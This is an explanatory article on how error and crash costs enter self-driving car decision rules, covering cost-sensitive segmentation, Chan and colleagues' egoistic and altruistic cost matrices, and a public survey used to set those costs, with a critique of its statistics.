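# Using public moral judgements to set the costs in self-driving car decision rules

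## How costs enter a self-driving car's decisions

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes using data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). These sensors can't show with certainty what is on the road or what will happen next, so the software works with probabilities. For example, the shape ahead is probably road surface but may be a person, and the oncoming bus will probably keep to its lane. A decision rule is a procedure that turns such probabilities into one choice, such as how to label an object or which manoeuvre to make. Most decision rules contain numbers for how bad each possible error or crash would be, whether or not anyone chose them deliberately. Engineers call these numbers costs, although they need not represent money.

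Someone has to choose the costs in a self-driving car's decision rules. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, note that the car's designer is currently the one mainly responsible for balancing safety, speed and ethics. A rival proposal is to ask ordinary people how bad the errors or crashes are and build their answers into the software.

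Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2023), in *What should AI see?*, give a simple case in which probabilities are not enough to choose an action. A perception system rates an object 51% likely to be road and 49% likely to be a human. Road is more likely, but wrongly treating a human as road may kill someone, while wrongly treating road as a human would usually cause only a needless emergency stop. The probabilities don't measure how much worse the first mistake is.

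### Choosing a label

The perception software in this example performs semantic segmentation: it assigns a class such as road, person or car to every pixel of a camera image. For an input x, a neural network computes a probability p(y|x) for each class y. The designer adds a cost matrix, a table whose entry c(k,y) is the cost of reporting class k when the true class is y. Correct reports cost nothing. The rule is then to report the class k with the lowest expected cost:

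minimise over k: Σ c(k,y) · p(y|x), summed over all classes y

The rule is older than self-driving cars. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set it out for machine learning in general and stressed that it can be best to act as if the less probable class were the true one, odd as that looks. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

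Chan and colleagues work through an example with two classes, street and dog. The network assigns a probability of 60% to street and 40% to dog. Mistaking a dog for street has a cost of 2, and mistaking street for a dog has a cost of 1.

- Reporting street has an expected cost of 0 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.
- Reporting dog has an expected cost of 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.6.

So the software reports a dog, although street was more probable.

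With two classes the whole matrix comes down to a single threshold. Let p be the probability that a patch of the image shows a person, so that 1 − p is the probability of road. Reporting a person has an expected cost of c(person,road) × (1 − p), where the first word in the bracket is the class reported and the second the true class. Reporting road has an expected cost of c(road,person) × p. The first is smaller than the second exactly when

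p > c(person,road) / (c(person,road) + c(road,person))

Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive the same formula for any pair of classes. In the dog example it gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 2), or one third, which 40% exceeds. If overlooking a person is 9 times as bad as a false report of one, the threshold falls to 10%, and at 999 times as bad it falls to 0.1%. In the 51-to-49 case, the label changes to human once overlooking a human counts as more than about 1.04 times as bad as the opposite error, and hardly anyone would dispute that it is. Public opinion about the exact ratio matters much more when the network puts the probability of a person at 5% or 1%.

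Most systems use no explicit costs and report the most probable class. This highest-probability rule, also called the maximum a-posteriori rule or Bayes decision rule, is the special case in which all errors have the same cost. If each error has a cost of 1, the expected cost of reporting class k is the total probability of the other classes, 1 − p(k|x), which is smallest for the most probable class. In the two-class formula, equal costs give a threshold of one half.

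Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) conclude in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* that leaving costs out is itself a choice of costs, and one that few people would endorse if they saw it written down. A decision rule without explicit costs makes the fewest errors overall. But when the network is very unsure, the rule tends to choose the classes that fill most of the training images over people and traffic signs, which take up few pixels.

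Multiplying every cost by the same positive number does not change the car's decisions. With costs of 200 and 100 in place of 2 and 1, the expected costs in the dog example become 80 and 60, and the rule still chooses dog. Elkan compares this to changing the unit of account. This makes it easier to survey the public, because respondents only have to say how many times worse an overlooked pedestrian is than some other error, not how bad it is in absolute terms. A respondent who rates both the overlooked person and the false report as ten times as bad as a neighbour does may seem more cautious, but both sets of answers produce identical behaviour in the car. The number of ratios grows quickly with the number of classes. Cityscapes, a collection of street images that researchers often use to train such networks, has 19 classes, which gives 19 × 18 = 342 possible confusions and 341 ratios to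 fill in.

Ling and Sheng point out that methods of this type rely on accurate probability estimates. If a network gives a 5% probability of a person to image patches that actually show one 15% of the time, a 10% threshold will miss those people, even if the costs used to set it were chosen carefully.

### Missed people and false alarms

Recall and precision describe how changing the costs affects perception. When the system is detecting people, recall is the fraction of pixels showing people that it labels as people. Precision is the fraction of pixels it labels as people that do show people.

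Raising the cost of overlooking a person lowers the threshold, so the software labels more of the image as people. Recall rises or stays the same, but precision usually falls because the added pixels are less likely to show a person. Chan and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with three versions of one detection. The narrowest has 25% recall and 100% precision, a broader one has 50% of each, and the broadest has 100% recall and 44% precision. A car tuned like the broadest version would overlook no one, but it would also brake for people who are not there, so few people would want to ride in it or drive behind it.

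The same tension arises in braking decisions. *Check Your Blind Spots*, a paper from November 2026, tests a method in which the car's planning software picks which regions of the camera image to process closely. It reports that the method braked with higher precision than a reference system that processed about four times as many pixels. Where the two disagreed, the new method mostly avoided unnecessary braking. The reference system's recall was 2.0 to 4.2 percentage points higher, and the difference was statistically significant on one of the datasets. Whether the higher precision justifies the lower recall depends on the relative cost of a missed braking and a needless one.

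Designers have made this trade-off on public roads, once with a fatal result. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and labelled her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed the label, it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict her path. When it did register an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in that pause because it was concerned that false alarms would set off extreme manoeuvres, and it relied on the human operator, who was looking down, to step in. The pause in effect set a cost for false alarms, even if Uber's engineers never wrote one down.

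### Choosing a manoeuvre

A label is only an input to the next decision, which is what the car should do. The rule has the same shape. For each available manoeuvre, multiply the probability of every possible outcome by the cost of that outcome, add up the products, and take the manoeuvre with the lowest total. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, writes the total for a manoeuvre X as

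f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x|X), summed over the possible outcomes x

where s(x) is the severity of outcome x and P(x|X) its probability if the car carries out X.

Goodall gives the example of a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can swerve off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving no other vehicle. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash involving two vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which works if the bus corrects its course and otherwise ends in a severe crash. The bus has drifted so far that a correction is unlikely.

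Changing the severity values, s, can change the car's choice, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that leaving the bridge has a severity of 100, the head-on crash 60 and the failed squeeze 90, with a 90% chance of failure. The totals are 100, 60 and 81, so the car hits the bus head-on. If those severities covered only the car's own occupant, and harm to the bus passengers added 50 to any crash with the bus, the totals would become 100, 110 and 126. The car would then drive off the bridge, although no probability had changed. Goodall calls severity the "most morally difficult component" of the formula, while working out the options and their probabilities is the hardest part technically.

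The bridge example is part of a larger argument that Goodall was among the first to make about cars. Even a faultless automated vehicle will sometimes crash. If it is waiting at a red light, hemmed in by other cars, it cannot escape a distracted truck driver coming up behind. A human will often have too little warning to take over, so the computer will control what happens just before impact. Programmers have time to think about the computer's response, which they settle months or years before the crash. If somebody is going to get hurt, their decision has a moral component. Goodall's first step is to have developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists agree on standards; the argument does not establish that the public should decide. Goodall also warns that simple choices of s give bad results. If the software measures damage in dollars, the car will hit the cheaper of two vehicles. If it measures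 expected injury, the car will hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without.

A dilemma is a situation in which every available manoeuvre harms someone. The usual model is the trolley problem, a thought experiment introduced by the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967. A runaway tram will kill five people unless it goes onto another track, where it will kill one. In the version for cars, a child runs into the road in front of a tunnel, and the car must hit either the child or the tunnel wall. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, finds such cases useful for isolating people's intuitions but a narrow guide, because real outcomes are rarely certain and there are usually more than two options.

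The alternative in that paper is ordinary risk calculation, with an example from a Google patent. A car is stuck behind a large truck that hides the traffic signal. Moving into the left lane would give it a better view, at some risk. The patent lists what could go wrong:

| Bad event | Cost | Probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
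| Vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Car loses its present camera view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Car loses information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |

These entries add up to 8, so the move is worth making if the better view is worth more than 8. A further entry adds 50 if the car has a right turn planned. Goodall cautions that the figures are examples and may not match any real system. In this example, hitting a pedestrian adds no more to the total than losing a camera view, because it is 10,000 times less likely. Someone who thought the pedestrian entry was ten times too low would raise the total from 8 to 17.

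The table also shows why comparing injuries only with one another is not enough to set the costs. Multiplying all costs by a constant still doesn't change the car's decisions, but those costs now include delay and lost information, so someone must also decide how much delay an injury is worth. Government agencies already publish values that allow this comparison. Goodall cites US Department of Transportation figures of $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time, which equate one death with roughly 700,000 hours of travel time.

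Current research on motion planning still combines the probability of a collision with its severity. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, define risk as expected severity and let severity depend on which parts of the vehicles collide. The planner in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) multiplies the probability of a collision by the estimated harm, separately for the car and for the other party. The choice of manoeuvre can depend on whose risk the planner counts. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated a left turn at a junction. A planner that counted only the risk from its own car's perspective turned ahead of another vehicle, while planners that counted the others' risk, or the average of both, stopped and let it pass.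 Over 683 scenarios, averaging raised the car's own risk cost by 7 to 9% and lowered that of each other road user by 8 to 22%, compared with counting only the car's own risk.

Costs on perception errors and costs on crash outcomes require different judgements, though they are easy to mix up. A confusion cost is assigned to a labelling mistake, such as classifying a person as road. Many of these mistakes harm nobody, because the person is far from the car's path or because radar or lidar detects what the camera software missed. To set this cost, a respondent has to guess the whole chain of events from the wrong label to an injury. An outcome cost is assigned to the injury itself, and the software supplies the probabilities.

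In practice, the boundary between perceiving an object and judging how bad it would be to hit it can blur. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) concerns a driverless car that hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley at low speed, injuring no one. One condition for such a collision was that the perception system had "assigned a low damage score" to the pole. Waymo did not explain how the software computes or uses the score, and it has since updated all 672 affected vehicles. But the score appears to be a measure of severity that the software assigns to an object at the perception stage.

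### Ways of asking

Researchers have tried several ways of eliciting people's judgements. In direct rating, people grade the severity of each error. Chan and colleagues used an online survey of this kind to fill in a cost matrix. In a paired choice, people see two possible outcomes and pick the one the car should bring about. In a choice experiment, people choose between options that differ in several attributes at once, such as the injuries and the legality of the manoeuvre, so that a statistical model can estimate the weight of each attribute. In simulated driving, people steer through the situation and the researcher records what they do. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) did this with immersive headset scenes in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*. Direct rating produces costs immediately, provided that people can handle the scale. With the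 other methods, people only have to choose or steer, but the researcher has to infer the costs from their behaviour.

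## Costs set by researchers: the egoistic and altruistic matrices

Before asking the public for costs, Chan and colleagues at the University of Wuppertal and Volkswagen measured how much the costs matter. In a 2019 study, they applied three cost matrices to the output of one trained network. The "altruistic" matrix favours everyone in traffic, pedestrians above all. The "egoistic" matrix favours the safety and comfort of the car's own passenger. The third matrix gives every error the same cost, which amounts to choosing the most probable label. The network and images stayed the same, so any difference in the labels came from the costs alone.

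### Nineteen classes in six groups

The images came from Cityscapes, a dataset that Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) describe in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. They filmed 50 cities, mostly in Germany, from a moving car in spring, summer and autumn, avoiding heavy rain and snow. Annotators outlined every object in 5,000 of the images, which took more than an hour and a half per image. Researchers treat these outlines as the truth when they score a network, although two annotators who labelled the same 30 images agreed on 96% of the pixels. The annotators used 30 classes, but Cordts and colleagues left the rarest out of the benchmark, which has 19.

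Filling in 342 confusion costs by hand would have been laborious, so Chan and colleagues merged the classes into six groups:

- **Road:** the road surface
- **Flat:** sidewalks and open terrain
- **Static:** buildings, walls, fences, poles, and parked motorcycles and bicycles
- **Info:** traffic lights and traffic signs
- **Human:** pedestrians and riders
- **Dynamic:** cars, trucks, buses and trains

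This left 30 costs to set. Mistaking one class for another in the same group, such as a car for a bus, costs 0.1. Sky belongs to no group, because the researchers thought that overlooking it endangers nobody. They gave any report of sky a cost of 1,000, which stops the software from using the label. Their published list does not assign vegetation, the one remaining class, to a group.

The grouping already contains value judgements. For example, a pedestrian and a cyclist get the same costs. Cityscapes also has no separate class for children, so a matrix built on its classes can't give them extra protection. Chan and colleagues call the grouping a first attempt and think a finer one would probably be better.

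### The two matrices

The researchers set every cost at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Each cell in the table below gives the altruistic cost first and the egoistic cost second.

| Reported as | Truly road | Truly flat | Truly static | Truly info | Truly human | Truly dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 1 / 1 | 10 / 1,000 | 100 / 100 | 1,000 / 10 | 100 / 100 |
| Flat | 1 / 1 | 0 | 10 / 1,000 | 100 / 100 | 1,000 / 10 | 100 / 100 |
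| Static | 1 / 10 | 1 / 1 | 0 | 100 / 1,000 | 100 / 1 | 10 / 10 |
| Info | 1 / 10 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 / 1 | 100 / 10 |
| Human | 1 / 10 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1,000 | 100 / 100 | 0 | 10 / 100 |
| Dynamic | 1 / 10 | 1 / 10 | 1 / 1,000 | 100 / 100 | 1,000 / 100 | 0 |

The altruistic matrix assigns a cost of 1,000 to mistaking a person for road and 10 to mistaking a building for road. The egoistic matrix swaps these two costs, presumably because driving into a wall injures the passenger. With the altruistic costs, and only road and person to choose between, the software reports a person whenever the probability of one exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

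The egoistic matrix works less directly. Taking a person for road and taking road for a person both cost 10, so between these two labels the software still picks the more probable one. People disappear because of the static group. Labelling a person as static costs only 1, while labelling a static object as a person costs 1,000. Suppose that the network gives a pixel a 70% probability of showing a person, 29% of road and 1% of something static. The expected costs are then:

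- Person: 10 × 0.29 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 12.9
- Road: 10 × 0.70 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 17
- Static: 10 × 0.29 + 1 × 0.70 = 3.6

The software reports a static object, which the network considered very unlikely, instead of a person, which it considered probable. Under the altruistic matrix, the software would report a person.

### How the labels changed

Chan and colleagues used DeepLabv3+, a publicly available segmentation network that others had already trained on Cityscapes. They ran it on the 500 validation images, which it had not trained on. They scored the street region, where road is the most common class, separately from the sidewalk region on either side of it. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published recall and precision, give the number of person pixels missed and the number of pixels falsely labelled as a person for every 100 pixels that show a person.

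| Region | Costs | Recall | Precision | Missed, per 100 | False, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | Altruistic | 99.81% | 41.12% | 0.2 | 143 |
| Street | Equal | 94.98% | 89.87% | 5.0 | 11 |
| Street | Egoistic | 70.07% | 93.88% | 29.9 | 5 |
| Sidewalk | Altruistic | 99.86% | 39.42% | 0.1 | 153 |
| Sidewalk | Equal | 93.93% | 88.36% | 6.1 | 12 |
| Sidewalk | Egoistic | 54.81% | 95.07% | 45.2 | 3 |

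With altruistic costs, the software misses almost no part of any person, but more than half of what it labels as a person is something else. A car that acted on these labels alone would often brake unnecessarily. Some false pixels may only widen the outline of a real pedestrian, and these would not cause a false stop. But the researchers also mapped patches labelled as a person where there was none, and the altruistic matrix produced many of them.

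With egoistic costs, the software missed 30% of the person pixels in the street and 45% on the sidewalk. The sidewalk misses matter because someone about to step into the road is usually standing there. These are percentages of pixels, not of pedestrians the car would fail to notice. With equal costs, the network mostly missed small parts of people behind cars or around corners. With egoistic costs, it left many people out of its labels entirely.

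If the egoistic car mistook a pedestrian for a pole or a wall, it would probably still try to avoid hitting the object, but it would have no basis for predicting that the object would move. The Uber car in Tempe likewise failed to predict the path of a woman it had mislabelled.

It is also unclear whether the egoistic costs would benefit the passenger. In the street region, precision for buildings fell from 80.99% with equal costs to 15.15% with egoistic costs, so most of what the software then labelled as building was something else. Real buildings probably take up little of that region, which keeps the absolute number of errors down, but a car that brakes for buildings that aren't there is uncomfortable and unsafe for the passenger. The altruistic matrix also lowered building precision, to 22.56%. Setting costs with one class in mind can make the labels for another less accurate, and this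 is hard to foresee from the matrix.

Changing from equal to altruistic costs in the street region adds about 27 false person pixels for each missed pixel it prevents. That is worthwhile for someone who thinks a missed pixel is 100 times as bad as a false one, but not for someone who thinks it is 10 times as bad. Changing from equal to egoistic costs is much harder to defend, because the software misses about four more real person pixels for each false one it avoids.

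### Averaging the matrices

The researchers also tested mixtures. They multiplied each matrix by a weight and added the results cell by cell:

C = α · C(equal) + β · C(altruistic) + γ · C(egoistic)

The three weights are zero or more and add up to 1. The possible mixtures form a triangle with one of the original matrices at each corner. Chan and colleagues coloured this triangle by recall, once for people and once for buildings.

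Averaging the equal-cost and altruistic matrices with equal weights produces a rule close to the altruistic one, rather than midway between the two. If every error in the equal-cost matrix costs 1, mistaking a person for road costs 500.5 in the averaged matrix, while the opposite error still costs 1. The software then reports a person when the probability of one is at least about 0.2%, compared with 0.1% under the altruistic matrix and 50% under the equal-cost matrix. Even giving the altruistic matrix a weight of 1% lowers the threshold to about 8%.

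The reason is that an average, unlike a decision based on a single matrix, depends on the absolute size of the numbers. A matrix multiplied by ten counts ten times as much. The same thing can happen when researchers average costs from many respondents, because people who give large numbers pull the result towards their own view.

### Costs based on rarity

The maximum likelihood rule, a well-known alternative, seems to avoid setting costs by hand. It divides the probability of each class by that class's share of the training pixels, then picks the class with the highest result. This is the same as making the cost of overlooking a class inversely proportional to its share, so missing a rarer class counts as a worse error. In the 2020 conference paper *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation*, Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues present the rule as "a way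 out" of the ethical problems of choosing explicit numbers.

It is not much of a way out, because the composition of the dataset then sets the costs. In Cityscapes, road pixels outnumber person pixels by about 25 to 1. Between those two classes, the rule therefore treats overlooking a person as 25 times as bad as the opposite error, and the software reports a person from a probability of about 4%. Volkswagen's own image collection includes motorways and country roads, and there the ratio is about 115 to 1. The threshold falls to about 0.9%. A pedestrian's safety would thus depend on how many other pedestrians the camera car happened to pass. (The researchers actually calculated the shares for each position in the image, so their thresholds vary from place to place.)

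Rarity is also a poor measure of importance. In *MetaFusion*, Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) found that walls, fences and poles take up about as few pixels in Cityscapes as pedestrians do. The rule could therefore have favoured a fence over a person, which they considered contrary to common sense. They avoided this by first merging the classes into eight broad categories, including "human", so the supposedly neutral rule still relied on a human judgement about what matters.

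The maximum likelihood rule has effects similar to those of the altruistic matrix. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation*, trained a different network on 19,800 of Volkswagen's images and tested it on 200 others. Changing from the highest-probability rule to maximum likelihood raised average recall for people from 48.1% to 73.1% but lowered precision from 61.1% to 37.4%. The share of person patches that the software missed completely fell from 36% to 17%. However, the software now predicted 857 separate patches of people, when the images contained 368.

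The *MetaFusion* experiments with a DeepLabv3+ network on Cityscapes gave similar results. The number of human patches that the software missed fell from 679 to 421, while false detections rose from 774 to 3,003, or nearly nine more false detections for each additional human patch found. Chan and colleagues then added a second program to check the extra detections and discard doubtful ones. This left 508 missed patches and 1,272 false detections, or about three additional false detections for each additional patch found. Better engineering can reduce the number of false detections that come with finding more people, but someone still has to decide how many are acceptable.

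### What was not measured

Chan and colleagues made up the egoistic and altruistic costs for the experiment. They write that the matrices are not meant to represent either attitude accurately and are not the most extreme ones possible. The results therefore show that costs can change the labels a great deal, but they don't show how a car would perceive the street if it used costs set by actual selfish or unselfish people.

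The study also measured only the labels that one network assigned to still images, not braking or steering. A moving car gets many images of the same pedestrian, so it may detect someone it missed in the previous image, and a false detection that lasts for one image need not trigger the brakes. Radar or lidar may also correct the camera's errors. Chan and colleagues list the effects on combining sensors and on planning the car's path as open questions. Until someone measures these effects, nobody can convert a recall of 70% or a precision of 41% into a number of collisions or needless stops.

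### Who should supply the numbers

The 2019 study doesn't recommend a matrix, but it describes three ways to justify one. The first is to start from a moral rule. In 2017 a German government ethics commission stated that protecting individuals takes precedence over all other utilitarian considerations. A strict reading might forbid the software from ever classifying a human as anything else, which would mean assigning that error an infinite cost. Since the network gives every class at least a tiny probability at every pixel, the software would then have to label the entire image as human. A usable version of the rule therefore needs a finite cost.

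Another way to set the costs is to compare the consequences of different matrices, as the experiment began to do with recall and precision. But choosing between those consequences again requires a view on how bad each error is. The remaining way is to poll people and follow the majority, but the researchers warn that answers may differ strongly between cultures.

In their later paper, Chan and colleagues list who could make the decision: the software engineer, the company, a trained ethicist, technical standards bodies, politicians, judges or the public. They do not settle who has the right to decide, but they try asking the public through an online survey.

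## A public survey that filled in the cost matrix

Chan and colleagues ran an online survey from June 2019 to November 2020, in which 520 people gave 5,045 answers about how serious various labelling errors by a self-driving car would be. The researchers averaged the answers into cost matrices, applied these to the output of a trained network, and counted the pedestrians that the software missed. The software missed fewer pedestrians with every survey matrix than with equal costs. But among the survey matrices, those from groups that rated overlooking a person as more serious led to more missed pedestrians.

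### What the respondents rated

Each question showed a street photograph from Cityscapes with one object, such as a pedestrian, marked in red. Respondents rated how serious it would be if the car mistook this object for something else, using a separate slider for each of the five other class groups. They rated each confusion relative to a reference mistake, taking a car for a bus. The slider's seven positions rose in powers of ten from 1 (as serious as the reference mistake) to 1,000,000 times as serious. The survey described 10 as nearly harmless, 100 as fairly harmless and 1,000,000 as fatal. The researchers chose such large steps because, in their earlier work, the labels had changed gradually only when the costs increased exponentially.

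The six groups were nearly the same as those Chan and colleagues used in 2019, but the researchers moved bicycles and motorcycles from the static group to the dynamic one and added vegetation to the static group. They again left out sky.

One answer fills one column of the cost matrix. If the marked object is a person, the five ratings are the costs of mistaking a person for road, sidewalk, a building, a sign or a vehicle. The costs of the reverse errors, such as mistaking road for a person, come from other questions, in which a stretch of road is marked. The software's decision between road and person depends on the ratio of these two costs. Respondents' answers set that ratio, but no question showed them the two errors side by side.

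The survey also randomly assigned each person to answer for the whole session as either a passenger of the self-driving car or a road user outside it. Both groups saw the same photographs, all taken from inside a car, and only a line of text asked the outside group to imagine being on the street. This is a weak way to change someone's point of view, so a small difference between the groups would not prove that passengers and pedestrians want nearly the same thing.

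### Who answered

Of the 509 respondents who gave their age, 474 (93%) were 29 or younger, and only 15 were over 39. About two thirds had a school-leaving certificate as their highest qualification, and most of the rest had a university degree, which suggests that many were students. Humanities was the most common field of work or study, at 40%, followed by technology at 24%. Men made up 52% of respondents and women 47%.

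Chan and colleagues do not report the respondents' nationalities, but they translated the comments from German and describe the sample as regionally restricted, so most respondents probably lived in Germany or spoke German. The respondents were volunteers, and the researchers suspect that many were already interested in the subject.

About 85% of respondents had a driving licence. 45% mainly used public transport, 38% mainly drove, 9% mostly walked and 5% mostly cycled. The people who answered as outside road users were therefore mostly public transport users and drivers imagining themselves on foot, and hardly any of them were old. The paper's subtitle refers to "the public's opinion", which overstates how representative the sample is, but the sample is good enough for testing whether the method works at all.

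### The average costs

Chan and colleagues published their averages as powers of ten. The table below converts them into thousands, with the passenger group's cost first and the outside group's second. A cost of 55 means that the group rated the error, on average, 55,000 times as serious as mistaking a car for a bus.

| Reported as | Truly road | Truly flat | Truly static | Truly info | Truly human | Truly dynamic |
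|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 13 / 26 | 9.3 / 23 | 5.6 / 10 | 55 / 324 | 9.3 / 51 |
| Flat | 7.9 / 5.1 | 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.5 / 1.1 | 2.6 / 9.8 | 2.0 / 2.5 |
| Static | 2.2 / 5.0 | 0.3 / 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 / 0.3 | 3.2 / 3.6 | 1.2 / 2.9 |
| Info | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0 | 3.2 / 5.0 | 1.3 / 1.2 |
| Human | 5.2 / 10.7 | 1.0 / 1.1 | 1.1 / 1.4 | 2.6 / 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 / 3.2 |
| Dynamic | 2.6 / 5.9 | 1.5 / 0.7 | 1.1 / 1.4 | 2.6 / 2.2 | 1.5 / 1.4 | 0 |

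Both groups rated mistaking a person for road as the worst error. Almost all the other high costs are also in the top row, where the software labels something else as road. This makes sense because a car drives on what its software labels as road. The outside group rated mistaking a person for road about six times as high as the passenger group did, and mistaking a vehicle for road about five times as high.

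The two groups nearly agreed on the seriousness of mistaking a person for a vehicle, which the passenger group rated at about 1,500 and the outside group at about 1,400. This is the only error of overlooking a person that the outside group rated as less serious than the passenger group did.

Women gave higher average costs than men in 27 of the 30 cells, including all five for overlooking a person. The largest gap was again for mistaking a person for road, which women put at about 450,000 and men at about 40,000.

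These averages are all far less one-sided than the researchers' altruistic matrix from 2019, in which taking a person for road was 1,000 times as bad as taking road for a person (a false alarm). The ratio is about 30 for the outside group and for women, 10 for the passenger group and 7 for men. These ratios are lower because respondents also rated the false alarm as serious, at 5,000 to 14,000 times the reference mistake, not because they were indifferent to pedestrians. In the altruistic matrix, the false alarm had the lowest cost on the scale.

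### Whether the groups really differ

Averages from two groups of people always differ a little by chance. To check whether these differences were larger than that, Chan and colleagues adapted a standard test, the analysis of variance, to whole matrices. They converted each rating to its slider position, from 0 to 6, and computed

F = variation between the groups / variation within the groups

The numerator of F is a sum over every group and every cell of the matrix. Each term is the squared distance between the group's average and the overall average, multiplied by the number of answers behind the group's average. The denominator measures how widely individual answers scatter around their own group's average. A high F means the groups' averages are far apart compared with the usual disagreement inside a group.

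The researchers then shuffled the group labels a million times and recomputed F each time. If the groups did not differ, the real F should be similar to the shuffled ones. For the two perspectives, 0.52% of the shuffles gave a higher F than the real data. For women and men, none did, which the paper reports as p = 0.00%. Chan and colleagues conclude that perspective and gender both probably affect the costs people choose.

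This probably overstates the evidence, because the researchers appear to have shuffled answers rather than people. They describe randomly assigning "groups to any cost valuations", and a cost valuation is a single answer. Each person gave about ten answers, which are not independent of one another. If someone pushes every slider to the right, all ten of their high answers are in the same group in the real data. Shuffling single answers spreads them over both groups, where their effects largely cancel out, so the shuffled values of F are too small and the real value looks more unusual than it is. Shuffling people, with each person's answers kept together, would have avoided this.

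The size of the error depends on how consistent people are, which the paper doesn't report. A rule of thumb from survey statistics gives some idea. When each person gives m answers and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, an overall average is only as precise as one from 1/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) times as many independent answers. With 9.7 answers per person and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the 5,045 answers would be worth about 1,840. (The correction for a test over 30 separate cells would be somewhat different.)

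The result for perspective could well lose its significance under a corrected test. The result for gender is less likely to, since none of a million shuffles produced a stronger one, but only a reanalysis of the individual answers could settle whether either result holds.

Even a real difference between women and men would need careful interpretation. The survey randomly assigned perspectives but not gender, so the women and men in the sample may also differ in what they study or how they travel. If one group's costs are higher in nearly every cell, that group may just use the upper part of the scale more, which wouldn't necessarily change what the car does.

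The researchers also compared the average of all respondents with equal costs. The differences over all cells added up to 14.4, compared with about 4 between the two perspectives and slightly less between women and men. They take this to mean that people are fairly united when the alternative is treating every error alike. The totals are hard to verify, because no single cell in their comparison of perspectives differs by more than 0.37, yet the published averages for mistaking a person for road are 0.77 apart in the exponent. But the averages alone make the conclusion plausible, since the outside group's highest cost is about 2,400 times its lowest.

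### What the costs did to detection

Chan and colleagues applied the matrices to DeepLabv3+, the type of network they had used in 2019, and ran it on the 500 Cityscapes validation images. They report recall and precision for people, as well as the mean IoU (intersection over union), a common overall score for segmentation. A class's IoU is the area where its predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area the two cover, and the mean IoU is the average over the classes.

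The researchers also counted people instead of pixels. Each person's distance from the car can be estimated from the Cityscapes data. They drew one zone of 46.5 metres, which they took as the braking distance at 50 km/h, and a smaller one of 20.6 metres for 30 km/h. They counted a person as overlooked unless the software labelled more than half of that person's pixels as human.

| Costs from | Mean IoU | Recall, people | Precision, people | Overlooked within 46.5 m | Overlooked within 20.6 m |
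|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger group | 82.3% | 94.6% | 85.0% | 534 | 77 |
| Men | 82.0% | 94.2% | 85.6% | 550 | 79 |
| Women | 80.9% | 94.0% | 86.0% | 599 | 81 |
| Outside group | 81.1% | 93.7% | 86.2% | 607 | 82 |
| Equal costs | 90.0% | 91.8% | 88.2% | 745 | 90 |

The percentages beside the counts for the larger zone can't be right. The paper gives a total of 2,394 people but lists 534 overlooked people as 13.5%, which would require a total of about 3,950. The June 2022 preprint by Chan and colleagues has the same mismatch. The counts are still comparable, since every matrix was applied to the same images.

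With the passenger group's costs, the software overlooked 211 fewer people within the larger zone than with equal costs, a reduction of 28%. People more than 20.6 metres away accounted for 198 of the 211. At that distance people take up few pixels, so the network's predictions about them are less certain and the costs have more influence. Within 20.6 metres, the software overlooked 90 people with equal costs and 77 to 82 with the survey's matrices.

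The passenger group's costs reduced precision somewhat. Based on the published pixel totals, they added about 620,000 pixels falsely labelled as human, an increase of 36%, and about 400,000 correct ones, or about 1.6 false pixels for each additional correct one. In the street region, the altruistic matrix of 2019 had added about 27 false pixels for each additional correct one. Chan and colleagues suggest that the loss of precision may be acceptable given the lives at stake. They may well be right, as the sample images show slightly larger outlines around people, which should be harmless. But they did not count how often the software reported a person where there was nobody.

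Mean IoU fell from 90.0% to 81.6% for all respondents together, but the drop is probably less serious than it looks. The survey didn't include sky, so software using its costs never reports sky and labels those pixels as something else, which is likely to lower the precision of the classes it uses instead. Averaged over all classes, precision fell by nearly nine percentage points and recall by less than one. If the missing sky class is the reason, much of the loss comes from the survey's design, not from respondents' views about traffic.

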